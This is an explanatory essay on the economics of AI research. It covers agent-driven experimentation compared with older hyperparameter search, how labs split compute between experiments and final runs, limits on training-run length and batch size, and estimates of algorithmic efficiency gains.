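Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of methods researchers have used for years to tune models automatically. An AutoML program tries different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that people normally choose before training. It then uses the results to pick the next ones to try. Karpathy replied that his agent can rewrite any part of the code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. He called the older automated search for model designs "totally useless" by comparison.

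Ferreira and colleagues tested the criticism on Karpathy's own task. They took 14 settings from his code and gave nine search methods 24 hours of training time each, in five-minute runs. They repeated each search three times. TPE, the strongest of the older methods, compares the settings that have scored well so far with those that have scored badly, and tries more like the good ones.

| Method | Average best score (lower is better) |
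|---|---|
| Karpathy's original settings | 0.991 |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Settings chosen at random | 0.9873 |
| Agent free to edit the code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 |
| Agent free to edit the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Older method combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The critics were right about pure tuning, since an agent that could change only the 14 settings barely improved on the starting point and did worse than random choice. Letting the agent edit the code helped a great deal, as did using a better language model. Ferreira and colleagues rank the best code-editing agent just behind TPE, but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the usual variation between repeated runs, so the two are better described as tied.

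Combining the two approaches gave the best result. An older method, CMA-ES, proposed every experiment, but in 30 percent of cases a language model was given the proposal, along with CMA-ES's record of what had worked, and could replace it. The older methods kept track of results well. For example, only 11 percent of TPE's runs ran out of memory, against 56 percent of runs chosen at random. The language model added knowledge of how models like the one being trained usually behave.

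The 24 hours included training time but not the language models' inference time, so as a measure of calendar time the comparison favours the agents. Even so, the older methods reached the Qwen code-editing agent's score in about a quarter of the time.

Agents did less well on a longer task. Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, a summary of a test based on months of human research, reports that three agent systems, including autoresearch, mostly tuned hyperparameters and recovered 9.3 percent of the progress people had made. This fits the critics' description of what agents tend to do, though not necessarily of what they can do.

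### How laboratories divide their chips

Experiments compete for chips with final training runs and with customers. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing budget in 2024. They based this on reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training and recorded another $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and therefore counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024, bringing the R&D total to $5 billion. OpenAI spent a further $1.8 billion on running its models for users, so R&D used almost three-quarters of its computing budget.

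These numbers come from documents OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024 and include projections for the end of the year. The exact share is uncertain, but final runs would have to cost several times the estimate to make up most of the total.

The estimates for the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, start from the spending each disclosed when it went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu wanted to know whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by copying what already works. If they can, they should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax, at 23 percent, fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be at least 12 percent.

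Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, about 42 percent of its estimated total expenses of $9.7 billion.

During 2026, coding agents became another large use of computing power inside laboratories. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, shows how much its median researcher spent on agents each day. The amount was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and early July, and about $600 by late August. At a typical price of $2 an hour, $600 would rent twelve H100 chips for a full day. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

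The agents seem to have increased the number of experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company notes that use of agents increased as the number rose, but so did its supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The count therefore doesn't show how much of the rise came from agents and how much from more chips.

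There are no public figures for how the 2026 budgets divide among experiments, final runs and agents. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the division of research spending among people, data, experimental compute and running AI models as one of the biggest unknowns in forecasting AI progress. They ask companies to publish this breakdown.

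### What researchers wait for

The Forethought interviews of March 2024 are a more direct source on what slows researchers down. The interviewers asked the five researchers to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast as a person, while the supply of chips for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers estimated how much sooner one of their own past projects would have finished and how much faster AI would progress overall. They also considered how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if experiments never had bugs.

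| Researcher | Speed of a past project | AI progress overall | Experiments without bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' progress in 2 years | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' in 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' in 3 | 2 to 5 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' in 0.3 | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' in 1 | 1.05 times |

Most of the projects would have gone no more than about ten times faster with 900 times as much thinking available. Amdahl's law can turn these answers into a rough estimate of p, the share of a project's time spent waiting for computation. Suppose everything except computation becomes 30 times faster. A project that then goes 1.5 times faster must have spent about 65 percent of its time on computation, while one that goes ten times faster spent about 7 percent. The true shares could be higher, because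 the copies would probably need fewer experiments.

This range is too wide to support a firm conclusion. The researchers had worked on different projects, and several stressed how unsure they were. Their reasons are more useful than their estimates. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so extra thinking would only lengthen the queue. Another counted misguided questions among the bugs, as when someone runs an experiment and realises from the result that it answered the wrong question. Avoiding those mistakes could save a lot of machine time.

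Coding errors are less of a problem in large runs because researchers usually find them at a smaller scale first. They are more common in reinforcement learning. The five researchers disagreed most about whether companies allocate their chips and staff well. One thought better priorities would make little difference, while another thought they might make a project 10 to 100 times faster. The second view is hard to reconcile with the common belief that large companies already schedule their chips carefully, but that researcher was also considering the time teams lose on projects of doubtful value.

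Coding agents have since added another delay, the wait for human help. Help Net Security reports that in OpenAI's data for 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. An agent that stops for help at midnight may sit idle until morning. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and thinks a shortage of chips may matter more as other delays shrink.

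### Time between model releases

Companies now release models somewhat more often than they did in 2024. That year, Anthropic released Claude 3 in March, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, three to four months apart. It released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 less than three months later, in February 2026. Google released Gemini 2.0 ten months after Gemini 1.5 in 2024, with updates to Gemini 1.5 in between. It released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later.

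Many of these releases probably improved an existing model, and models trained from scratch have appeared less often than releases overall. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o 14 months later in May 2024, and GPT-4.5 9 months after that in February 2025. It is difficult to make a similar comparison for 2026 because companies seldom disclose which models they trained from scratch. Version numbers don't reliably identify them either. OpenAI used to increase training computation about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Releases have become more frequent, but it is unclear whether companies train new models from scratch much more often.

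The gap between releases can also be shorter than any of the projects behind them. OpenAI released its first o1 model in September 2024 and announced o3 three months later. GPT-4.5 was probably in training for much of the summer of 2024, and it took about nine months from the start of training to release. A company that starts a nine-month project every three months can release a model every three months. It can shorten the gap further by adding teams and chips, without making any single project faster.

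## When chips get faster, do AI training runs get shorter or larger?

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about two weeks to train. The same run would take under two hours on Colossus, a much newer supercomputer owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Epoch AI. AI companies have used the extra speed to train much larger models, and their training runs have become longer. GPT-4.5 probably took three to five and a half months to train.

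Epoch AI separated the growth in training computation for the largest models since 2018 into three parts.

| Quantity | Growth per year since 2018 |
|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times |
| Number of chips in a run | 1.69 times |
| Length of a run | 1.53 times |

Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute, more chips for about two-fifths, and longer runs for the remaining third. The growth rates of these three factors multiply to about 3.6 times per year, a little less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly, because the data for some models are incomplete.

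More recent figures are similar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, or about ten thousandfold in total. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times per year since 2023. The largest known data center has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100 chips. Training runs have kept getting longer, though more slowly than before, growing by about 1.4 times per year since 2020 in Epoch AI's sample of 38 large language models.

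Chips get 1.41 times faster and 1.69 times more numerous each year, so a run of fixed size would take less than half as long as it did the year before. Developers have used the added computing power for larger runs instead of shorter ones.

### Larger problems in the same time

Scientists who simulate physical systems had the same habit in the 1980s. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) described it at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Amdahl's law gives the time a better machine saves on a job of fixed size. Gustafson objected that people seldom use computers that way outside academic research. Engineers with a more powerful machine simulate a finer grid or more moments in time, until the job again takes as long as they are willing to wait. Gustafson therefore thought it more realistic to assume that "run time, not problem size, is constant".

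Suppose a program takes ten hours on one processor. It spends one hour starting up and reading data, which has to happen in order, and nine hours on calculations that several processors could share. The table shows two ways to use ten processors.

| | Same job, finished sooner | Larger job in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Serial work | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Shared work on ten processors | 0.9 hours | 9 hours |
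| Total time | 1.9 hours | 10 hours |
| Time one processor would need | 10 hours | 91 hours |
| Speedup | 5.3 times | 9.1 times |

Amdahl's law describes the first way. Gustafson's law describes the second, with the formula

speedup = s + (1 − s)N,

where N is the number of processors and s is the share of the running time that goes on serial work. Here s is 0.1 and N is 10, which gives 9.1.

The two laws are consistent. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that they use serial shares measured on different machines. The serial hour is 10 percent of the ten hours on the parallel machine, but only 1.1 percent of the 91 hours that one processor would need. With a serial share of 1.1 percent, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 9.1. Amdahl and Gustafson disagree about whether people use a better machine to finish the same job sooner or to run a larger one.

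Gustafson reported results for three programs that simulated stress in a beam, waves and fluid flow on a machine with 1,024 processors. When the problem grew with the machine, the speedups were between 1,016 and 1,021. For problems of fixed size in which 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the work was serial, Amdahl's law would have limited the speedup to about 110 to 200.

These results depended on serial work that stayed about the same as the simulations grew. AI training fits this condition less well, because a model that learns from more text usually needs more updates to its parameters, and those updates must happen one after another. Gustafson's law still describes well why faster chips haven't shortened the largest runs. More computation has consistently produced better models, so companies have had a strong reason to use any gain in speed for larger runs.

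### When waiting beats starting now

If next year's computers will be faster, someone with a very long computing job might finish sooner by waiting for them. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out when this is true. The paper was written partly as a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

Let T be the number of months the job would take on a computer bought today, and let d be the number of months in which the computing power available for a given price doubles. After a wait of w months, a new computer is 2^(w/d) times as fast, so the job finishes after

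w + T·2^(−w/d)

months. Waiting one more month adds a month to the first term and shortens the second. At the start, the second term falls by T·ln 2/d for each month of waiting, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Waiting therefore pays only if T·ln 2/d is greater than 1, or

T > d/ln 2.

If computing power doubles every 18 months, a job that would take more than about 26 months on today's hardware will finish sooner if it starts later. The best wait is (d/ln 2)·ln(T·ln 2/d), where d is the doubling time and T is how long the job would take on today's hardware. After that wait, the job takes about 26 months, whatever the value of T.

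| Time needed if started now | Best wait | Total time with the best wait | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 12 months | None |
| 26 months | None | 26 months | None |
| 41.2 months | 12 months | 38 months | 3 months |
| 60 months | 22 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| 120 months | 40 months | 66 months | 54 months |

Gottbrath and colleagues used the 41.2-month job as their example. A researcher could take a year off and still finish it three months early. This result depends on chips continuing to get faster. *Simulations* (2012), which covers computer simulation in physics, gives a later version of the calculation and warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

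AI chips currently improve by a factor of 1.49 per year. At that rate, waiting for better chips would finish a training run sooner only if the run would take more than about 30 months on today's chips. No known AI training run has lasted anywhere near that long, so a company that only wants to finish a given run as early as possible should start at once.

### The longest useful training run

AI companies have two reasons to wait besides better chips. Their budgets are rising, and researchers keep finding training methods that need less computation. In *The longest training run*, written for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) extended the calculation to include both. They asked a slightly different question: when should a company start training if it wants to release the best model it can by a certain date?

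An early start gives the run more time, and a late start gives it better chips. If chips improve at a continuous rate g per year, chips bought L years before the deadline are worse than the newest ones by a factor of e^(−gL). The total computation is then proportional to

L·e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. This is the same length as the 26-month threshold in the earlier calculation, expressed with a growth rate instead of a doubling time. A run longer than 1/g would lose to a rival that started later with better chips.

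In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which gives an annual growth rate, g, of 0.281 and a limit of about 3.6 years on the length of a training run. When better algorithms and larger budgets also make it advantageous to start later, their growth rates add to g and the limit falls.

| What improves during the wait | Longest useful run |
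|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

The last row addresses an objection that readers raised in the comments on *The longest training run*. Developers regularly save the state of a run and can resume it on better machines. If they can add new chips as money arrives, a growing budget is no longer a reason to delay the start. Improving algorithms are still a reason to wait in this model, because it assumes that developers choose the training method at the start and keep it. In practice they can change some parts of the method midway, which would allow longer runs.

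Epoch AI later recalculated the limit, assuming that each year algorithms become three times more efficient and chips give 1.35 times more performance per dollar. It got 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2. With the latest figure for chips, the limit is 8 months. Estimates of algorithmic progress affect the limit much more. The highest estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues, tenfold per year, would reduce it to 4.4 months. However, that estimate covers every stage of training, and developers can use some of the improvements in later stages without restarting the main run.

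The limit fits the lengths of real runs fairly well, but the model behind it doesn't match how developers choose those lengths. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 student project with mentors from Epoch AI, tested the model on 95 runs. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit at the time, 5.4 months. But the average run used a type of chip that had been on the market for two and a half years and gave about half the performance per dollar of a new one. Developers who wanted the most computation for their money would have used newer chips. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the student that they didn't plan around future chips because these were too hard to predict.

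Companies also have good reasons not to plan this way. New chips come out every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. A company also keeps its chips after a run and can use them for the next one, so buying many chips for a short run is less wasteful than it is in the model. If companies could rent any number of chips for any length of time, the model would imply that they should wait until the last moment and train on an enormous number at once.

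Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. It still expects a limit of about a year to hold. Stopping well short of the limit sacrifices little computation, which may be why real runs are shorter. In the formula above, a run of half the best length still gets 82 percent of the maximum computation.

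If training runs keep lengthening at the recent rate, they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range for that date is August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation, so once they stop lengthening, that growth will slow unless companies add chips faster.

### Faster chips and more chips

A chip that is twice as fast in every respect halves the length of a training run. Adding a second chip of the old kind halves it only if the two chips can split the work evenly without losing time.

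Not all parts of a chip's performance have improved equally, though. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the arithmetic speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while the speed at which they could read from and write to memory doubled only every four. At these rates, arithmetic would become about eleven times faster over eight years, and memory access four times faster. Any part of training that mainly moves data therefore speeds up less than the increase in arithmetic speed suggests.

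Some of the largest gains came from less precise arithmetic. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 saves memory, and on chips with special circuits for 16-bit numbers, calculations ran about eight times faster on average. At the usual rate of progress, a gain that size takes about seven years. Chipmakers have since moved to even shorter numbers, but they can't keep shortening them indefinitely.

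More chips help only with work that can happen at the same time. Training updates a model's parameters one step at a time, because each batch of text has to go through the model produced by the previous update. Within an update, each chip can take part of the batch, part of the calculation within a layer, or a few of the model's layers. In every case, the chips have to exchange results before the update is complete.

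### The critical batch size

The easiest way to use more chips is to make the batch larger and give each chip a piece of it. An update based on more text is more accurate, just as an opinion poll is more accurate when it includes more people. Developers can then make each update larger and need fewer of them. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, more text hardly improves the accuracy.

A formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 shows how the gains run out. If B is the critical batch size and b is the actual one, each update achieves

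1/(1 + B/b)

of the greatest improvement that a single update could bring. A batch a tenth of the critical size achieves 9 percent of it, a batch of the critical size 50 percent, and a batch ten times larger 91 percent. The first tenfold increase makes each update 5.5 times as useful. The second makes it only 1.8 times as useful, although it again takes ten times as many chips to do it in the same time. Once a run uses the critical batch size, larger batches can at most halve the number of updates.

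The critical batch size grows with the amount of text a model learns from, but more slowly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch size is 22.91·D^0.47, where D is the total amount of training text. Both are measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a trillion tokens, the formula gives batches of about 10 million tokens and therefore about 100,000 updates. For ten trillion, it gives batches of about 30 million tokens and about 340,000 updates. The experiments used less text than this, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but ten times as much text seems to require more than three times as many serial updates.

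A larger model doesn't need many more updates if the amount of text stays the same, according to the experiments in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026). But developers usually train larger models on more text, so the largest runs contain more serial updates than smaller ones. For the largest runs to finish in the same time, each update has to be faster.

Recent measurements suggest that batches can be larger than developers once thought. Many developers had estimated the critical batch size indirectly, from how much the suggested adjustments vary between examples. Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured it directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), using two open models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took saved copies from different points in training, continued training each one for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that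 didn't make the model noticeably worse.

The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. The indirect method had given values several orders of magnitude lower. Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model with a small batch that they doubled twice during training. It ended up slightly better than the original after 43 percent fewer updates. With enough chips to process the larger batches as quickly as the smaller ones, this would shorten a run by nearly half.

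The training method may also affect how large a batch can usefully be. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens did almost equally well with every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' formula puts the critical batch size for that amount of text at about 1.2 million tokens. The two studies define the threshold differently, so this is only weak evidence that the 2026 paper's method allows larger batches.

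### The minimum time for an update

Even with unlimited chips, each training update takes some time. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a three-month training run could be before this time became a problem.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. In training, the calculation then goes back through the layers to work out how to adjust the model. In a model with 100 blocks of layers, the two passes take at least 400 large multiplications in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that each one takes at least 9 millionths of a second, partly because a chip needs time to carry out even a tiny multiplication and partly because signals need time to travel between chips. Each update to the model therefore takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second.

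About 2 billion updates of that length fit into three months. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed batches of 4 million tokens and the common rule that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest possible run then uses roughly 10^31 FLOP. More chips would not make a larger run possible, because the extra capacity would sit idle while chips waited for each other.

A lower limit comes from the amount of data that chips have to move. With ordinary connections between H100 servers, a three-month run of about 10^28 FLOP is large enough that chips begin to lose a lot of time moving data. Companies can do larger runs by buying more chips and connections, but each new chip adds less.

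The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a twentieth of the lower limit. At a growth rate of five times per year, training runs would go from that size to the lower limit in less than two years and to the upper limit in about six.

Both limits are much stricter for shorter runs. A run half as long has time for half as many updates, and so half as much text. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the model should also be half as large, which reduces the computation to a quarter. A run the size of Grok 4's could therefore be shortened to about 20 days before the chips lost much time, and no number of chips could finish it in less than about 15 hours. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their limits could be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred, which would change these times by a factor of three to ten.

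Today's largest training runs could probably be much shorter. If the largest known data center used all its chips at 40 percent of their peak speed, it would need about ten days to do as much computation as Grok 4's training used. A company with that many chips could also do a run with ten times as much computation in about a hundred days, and the past few years suggest it would choose the larger run. It might choose the shorter run if quick results became more valuable, for example to speed up automated research.

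Newer hardware has already raised the lower limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that the fastest connections available in 2024 would raise it to about 10^30 FLOP. In a June 2026 benchmark, Microsoft trained on more than 8,000 chips in racks with very fast internal connections. According to Feedbagel's *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster*, each update took about 1.27 seconds, and this time barely changed as Microsoft added racks and increased the work in proportion. Each update took about 350 times the theoretical minimum, so the speed of a single signal does not yet limit such runs.

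The upper limit is harder to raise with better hardware. If engineers cut the delay in each step to a tenth, the largest possible run would grow a hundredfold, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that engineers can cut it much further with anything like present connections. Changes to training could raise the limit further. The limits grow with the square of the batch size, so batches of 17 million tokens, as in Merrill and colleagues' measurements, would raise them about eighteenfold. Wider models with fewer layers would also help because they have fewer steps in sequence, but researchers know little about how much performance such models would lose.

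### Which experiments do get shorter

Faster chips shorten a training test when its size stays the same. MLPerf is a regular industry competition to train a model to a set standard in the least time. Microsoft's MLPerf run on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, took 7.07 minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. The fastest result for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was 4.46 minutes on 1,024 chips (NVIDIA, 2026). These runs cover only a small part of the original training, which took up to 90 days for the largest models in the Llama 3 family. They are useful for comparing machines, but training a new model of that size would still take far longer.

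A complete training run that matches GPT-2 took a week in 2019 and under two hours in March 2026. Faster chips are only part of the reason. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The NanoGPT speedrun keeps the hardware fixed, so its 31-fold speedup came entirely from better methods and software.

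Researchers benefit in the same way when they check new code, compare small models or repeat an old experiment. They benefit less when a test has to grow with the largest models. A trial run that always uses 1 percent as much computation as the largest training run grows fivefold per year, while the leading AI supercomputers have become about 2.5 times more powerful per year. On a fixed share of the leading machine, that trial run would take about twice as long each year as it did the year before.

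## Does more computing power help researchers find better AI methods?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that more computing power can improve AI in two ways. A company can train a larger model with the methods it already has, or its researchers can test more ideas and find methods that get better results from the same chips. The first effect is fairly easy to measure by training the same kind of model at several sizes, but the second is harder to measure because nobody knows which methods researchers would have found with fewer machines.

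Better methods increase algorithmic efficiency, meaning a developer needs less training computation to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency doubles, the developer needs half as much computation.

### Slow machines and better algorithms before 2013

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that slow machines had held AI back for a generation. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Funding fell while the number of research groups grew, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

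Moravec thought more power also changed which methods worked. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text ran on 10-MIPS computers and used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

Moravec compared the rest of AI with computer chess. Computer companies gave chess programmers access to their largest machines throughout the decades when AI progress was slow, and the programs improved steadily until one beat the world champion in 1997. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power, because chess also attracted talented programmers and chip designers, and Moravec gave some of the credit to a handful of good ideas.

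*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compared gains from hardware with gains from algorithms in six fields: chess and Go programs, physics simulation, factoring large numbers, two kinds of general problem-solving software, and some forms of machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Algorithmic progress came mostly from many small improvements and was fairly smooth overall, though the data were often noisy. The research group AI Impacts later warned that the results stop in 2013, before machine learning sped up.

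Neural networks have since provided the best support for Moravec's argument. Researchers knew the basic method in the 1980s, but it became the dominant approach to image recognition only after 2012, when AlexNet, a network trained on graphics chips, won a major contest. But Grace's ratio soon looked too low for AI. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By comparison, Moore's law gives a gain of only about 32-fold in ten years.

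### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual improvements behind the factor of 22,000. They began with a small Transformer, the attention-based design that most language models have used since its introduction in 2017, and undid later improvements one at a time. Most had improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer itself, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with an allowance for untested improvements, such as better data, the total gain was below 100-fold.

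They then repeated the comparison at different sizes. Before the Transformer, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to the best results for each amount of computation, C:

Transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093)

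LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much computation cuts the rest of the loss by about 19 percent for the Transformer and 14 percent for the LSTM, so the gap between them widens as both models grow.

For example, a Transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP has a loss 1.83 above the minimum. Setting 39.7·C^(−0.067) equal to 1.83 shows that an LSTM needs about 9 × 10^19 FLOP to do as well, or 90 times as much. The same calculation at other sizes gives these results:

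| Computation for the Transformer | Loss above the minimum | Computation for an equally good LSTM | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 15 times |
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.83 | 9 × 10^19 | 90 times |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.19 | 5 × 10^22 | 540 times |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.78 | 3 × 10^25 | 3,200 times |

If the curves also hold for very small runs, they cross at about 10^13 FLOP, which an H100 could do in a hundredth of a second. A researcher who tested the two designs at that size would see no reason to switch.

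Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements together gave a gain of about 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP and 3,360-fold for runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the size they use for 2023. The larger gain is the product of three factors: 352 from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7 from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and 2.6 from everything else. The first two account for 88 percent of the progress, measured in doublings. The 20-fold gain for small runs is less than Moore's law gives in ten years, so for those runs the comparison with hardware is roughly what Grace found.

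Much of the apparent progress in AI methods may therefore come from a few old discoveries that become more valuable as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that all use the same methods. The models' efficiency rises by about 63 percent per year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The experiments reached at most about 10^18 FLOP, so most of the table is extrapolated far beyond the data. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total for 2023 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured results at 10^16 FLOP unchanged. Few people have tuned large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

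The study may also understate how much the gains from better methods depend on scale. It treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each word, as a constant twofold improvement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the advantage of these models grows with scale. One estimates a 7-fold advantage at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold advantage at only 10^20 FLOP. Because the estimates differ so much, the finding that the advantage grows seems more reliable than either figure.

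### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on text from the same collection, so they did not measure the effect of better data. Epoch AI's 2026 review of efficiency estimates concludes that data may account for much of the progress. Its best guess is that efficiency across all stages of training grows about tenfold per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Their designs seem too similar to explain such a difference.

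Developers once trained models on web pages with little filtering. They now select text much more carefully and use models to write more of it, often for tasks they want a new model to do well. They also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of the training computation. The 3 percent figure exaggerates how much computation distillation saves, because it leaves out the training of the larger model.

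Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of better text and better training recipes. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. For models trained with 10^19 FLOP, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The gains were mostly independent, so a better recipe helped about as much with old text as with new.

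The balance could be different for frontier models. Many improvements in model design mainly keep large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small tests don't show. Careful data selection may also matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped when computation was scarce, but not filtering at all worked best when there was enough.

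| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining at the scale of the time, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han, recipe and text together at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Epoch AI's best guess, all training | About 10 times |

These figures differ partly because they cover different stages and sizes of training, and little public data exists on the stages after pretraining. Epoch AI says the method behind the first estimate could be badly biased because it assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. It is safer to say that efficiency has improved several-fold per year at the frontier than to rely on any one number.

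### Predicting a large run from small ones

Researchers predict how an idea will work in a large run by training a series of small models of increasing size, fitting a curve to their error and extending it to the size they plan to train. If the new method's curve is lower than the old one's at that size, they have a reason to adopt it. They use similar curves, called scaling laws, to decide how large a model to train and on how much text.

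Small training runs can predict the results of much larger ones very well when the method stays the same. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The small runs also need relatively little computation. Meta's scaling-law experiments for Llama 3 used about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 0.2 percent of the computation for the largest model in that family, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025).

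The best-known failure concerned how to balance model size against the amount of training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from small runs that a developer with more computation should use most of it for a larger model. With ten times the computation, their formula gives a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this, and the rule was named after it.

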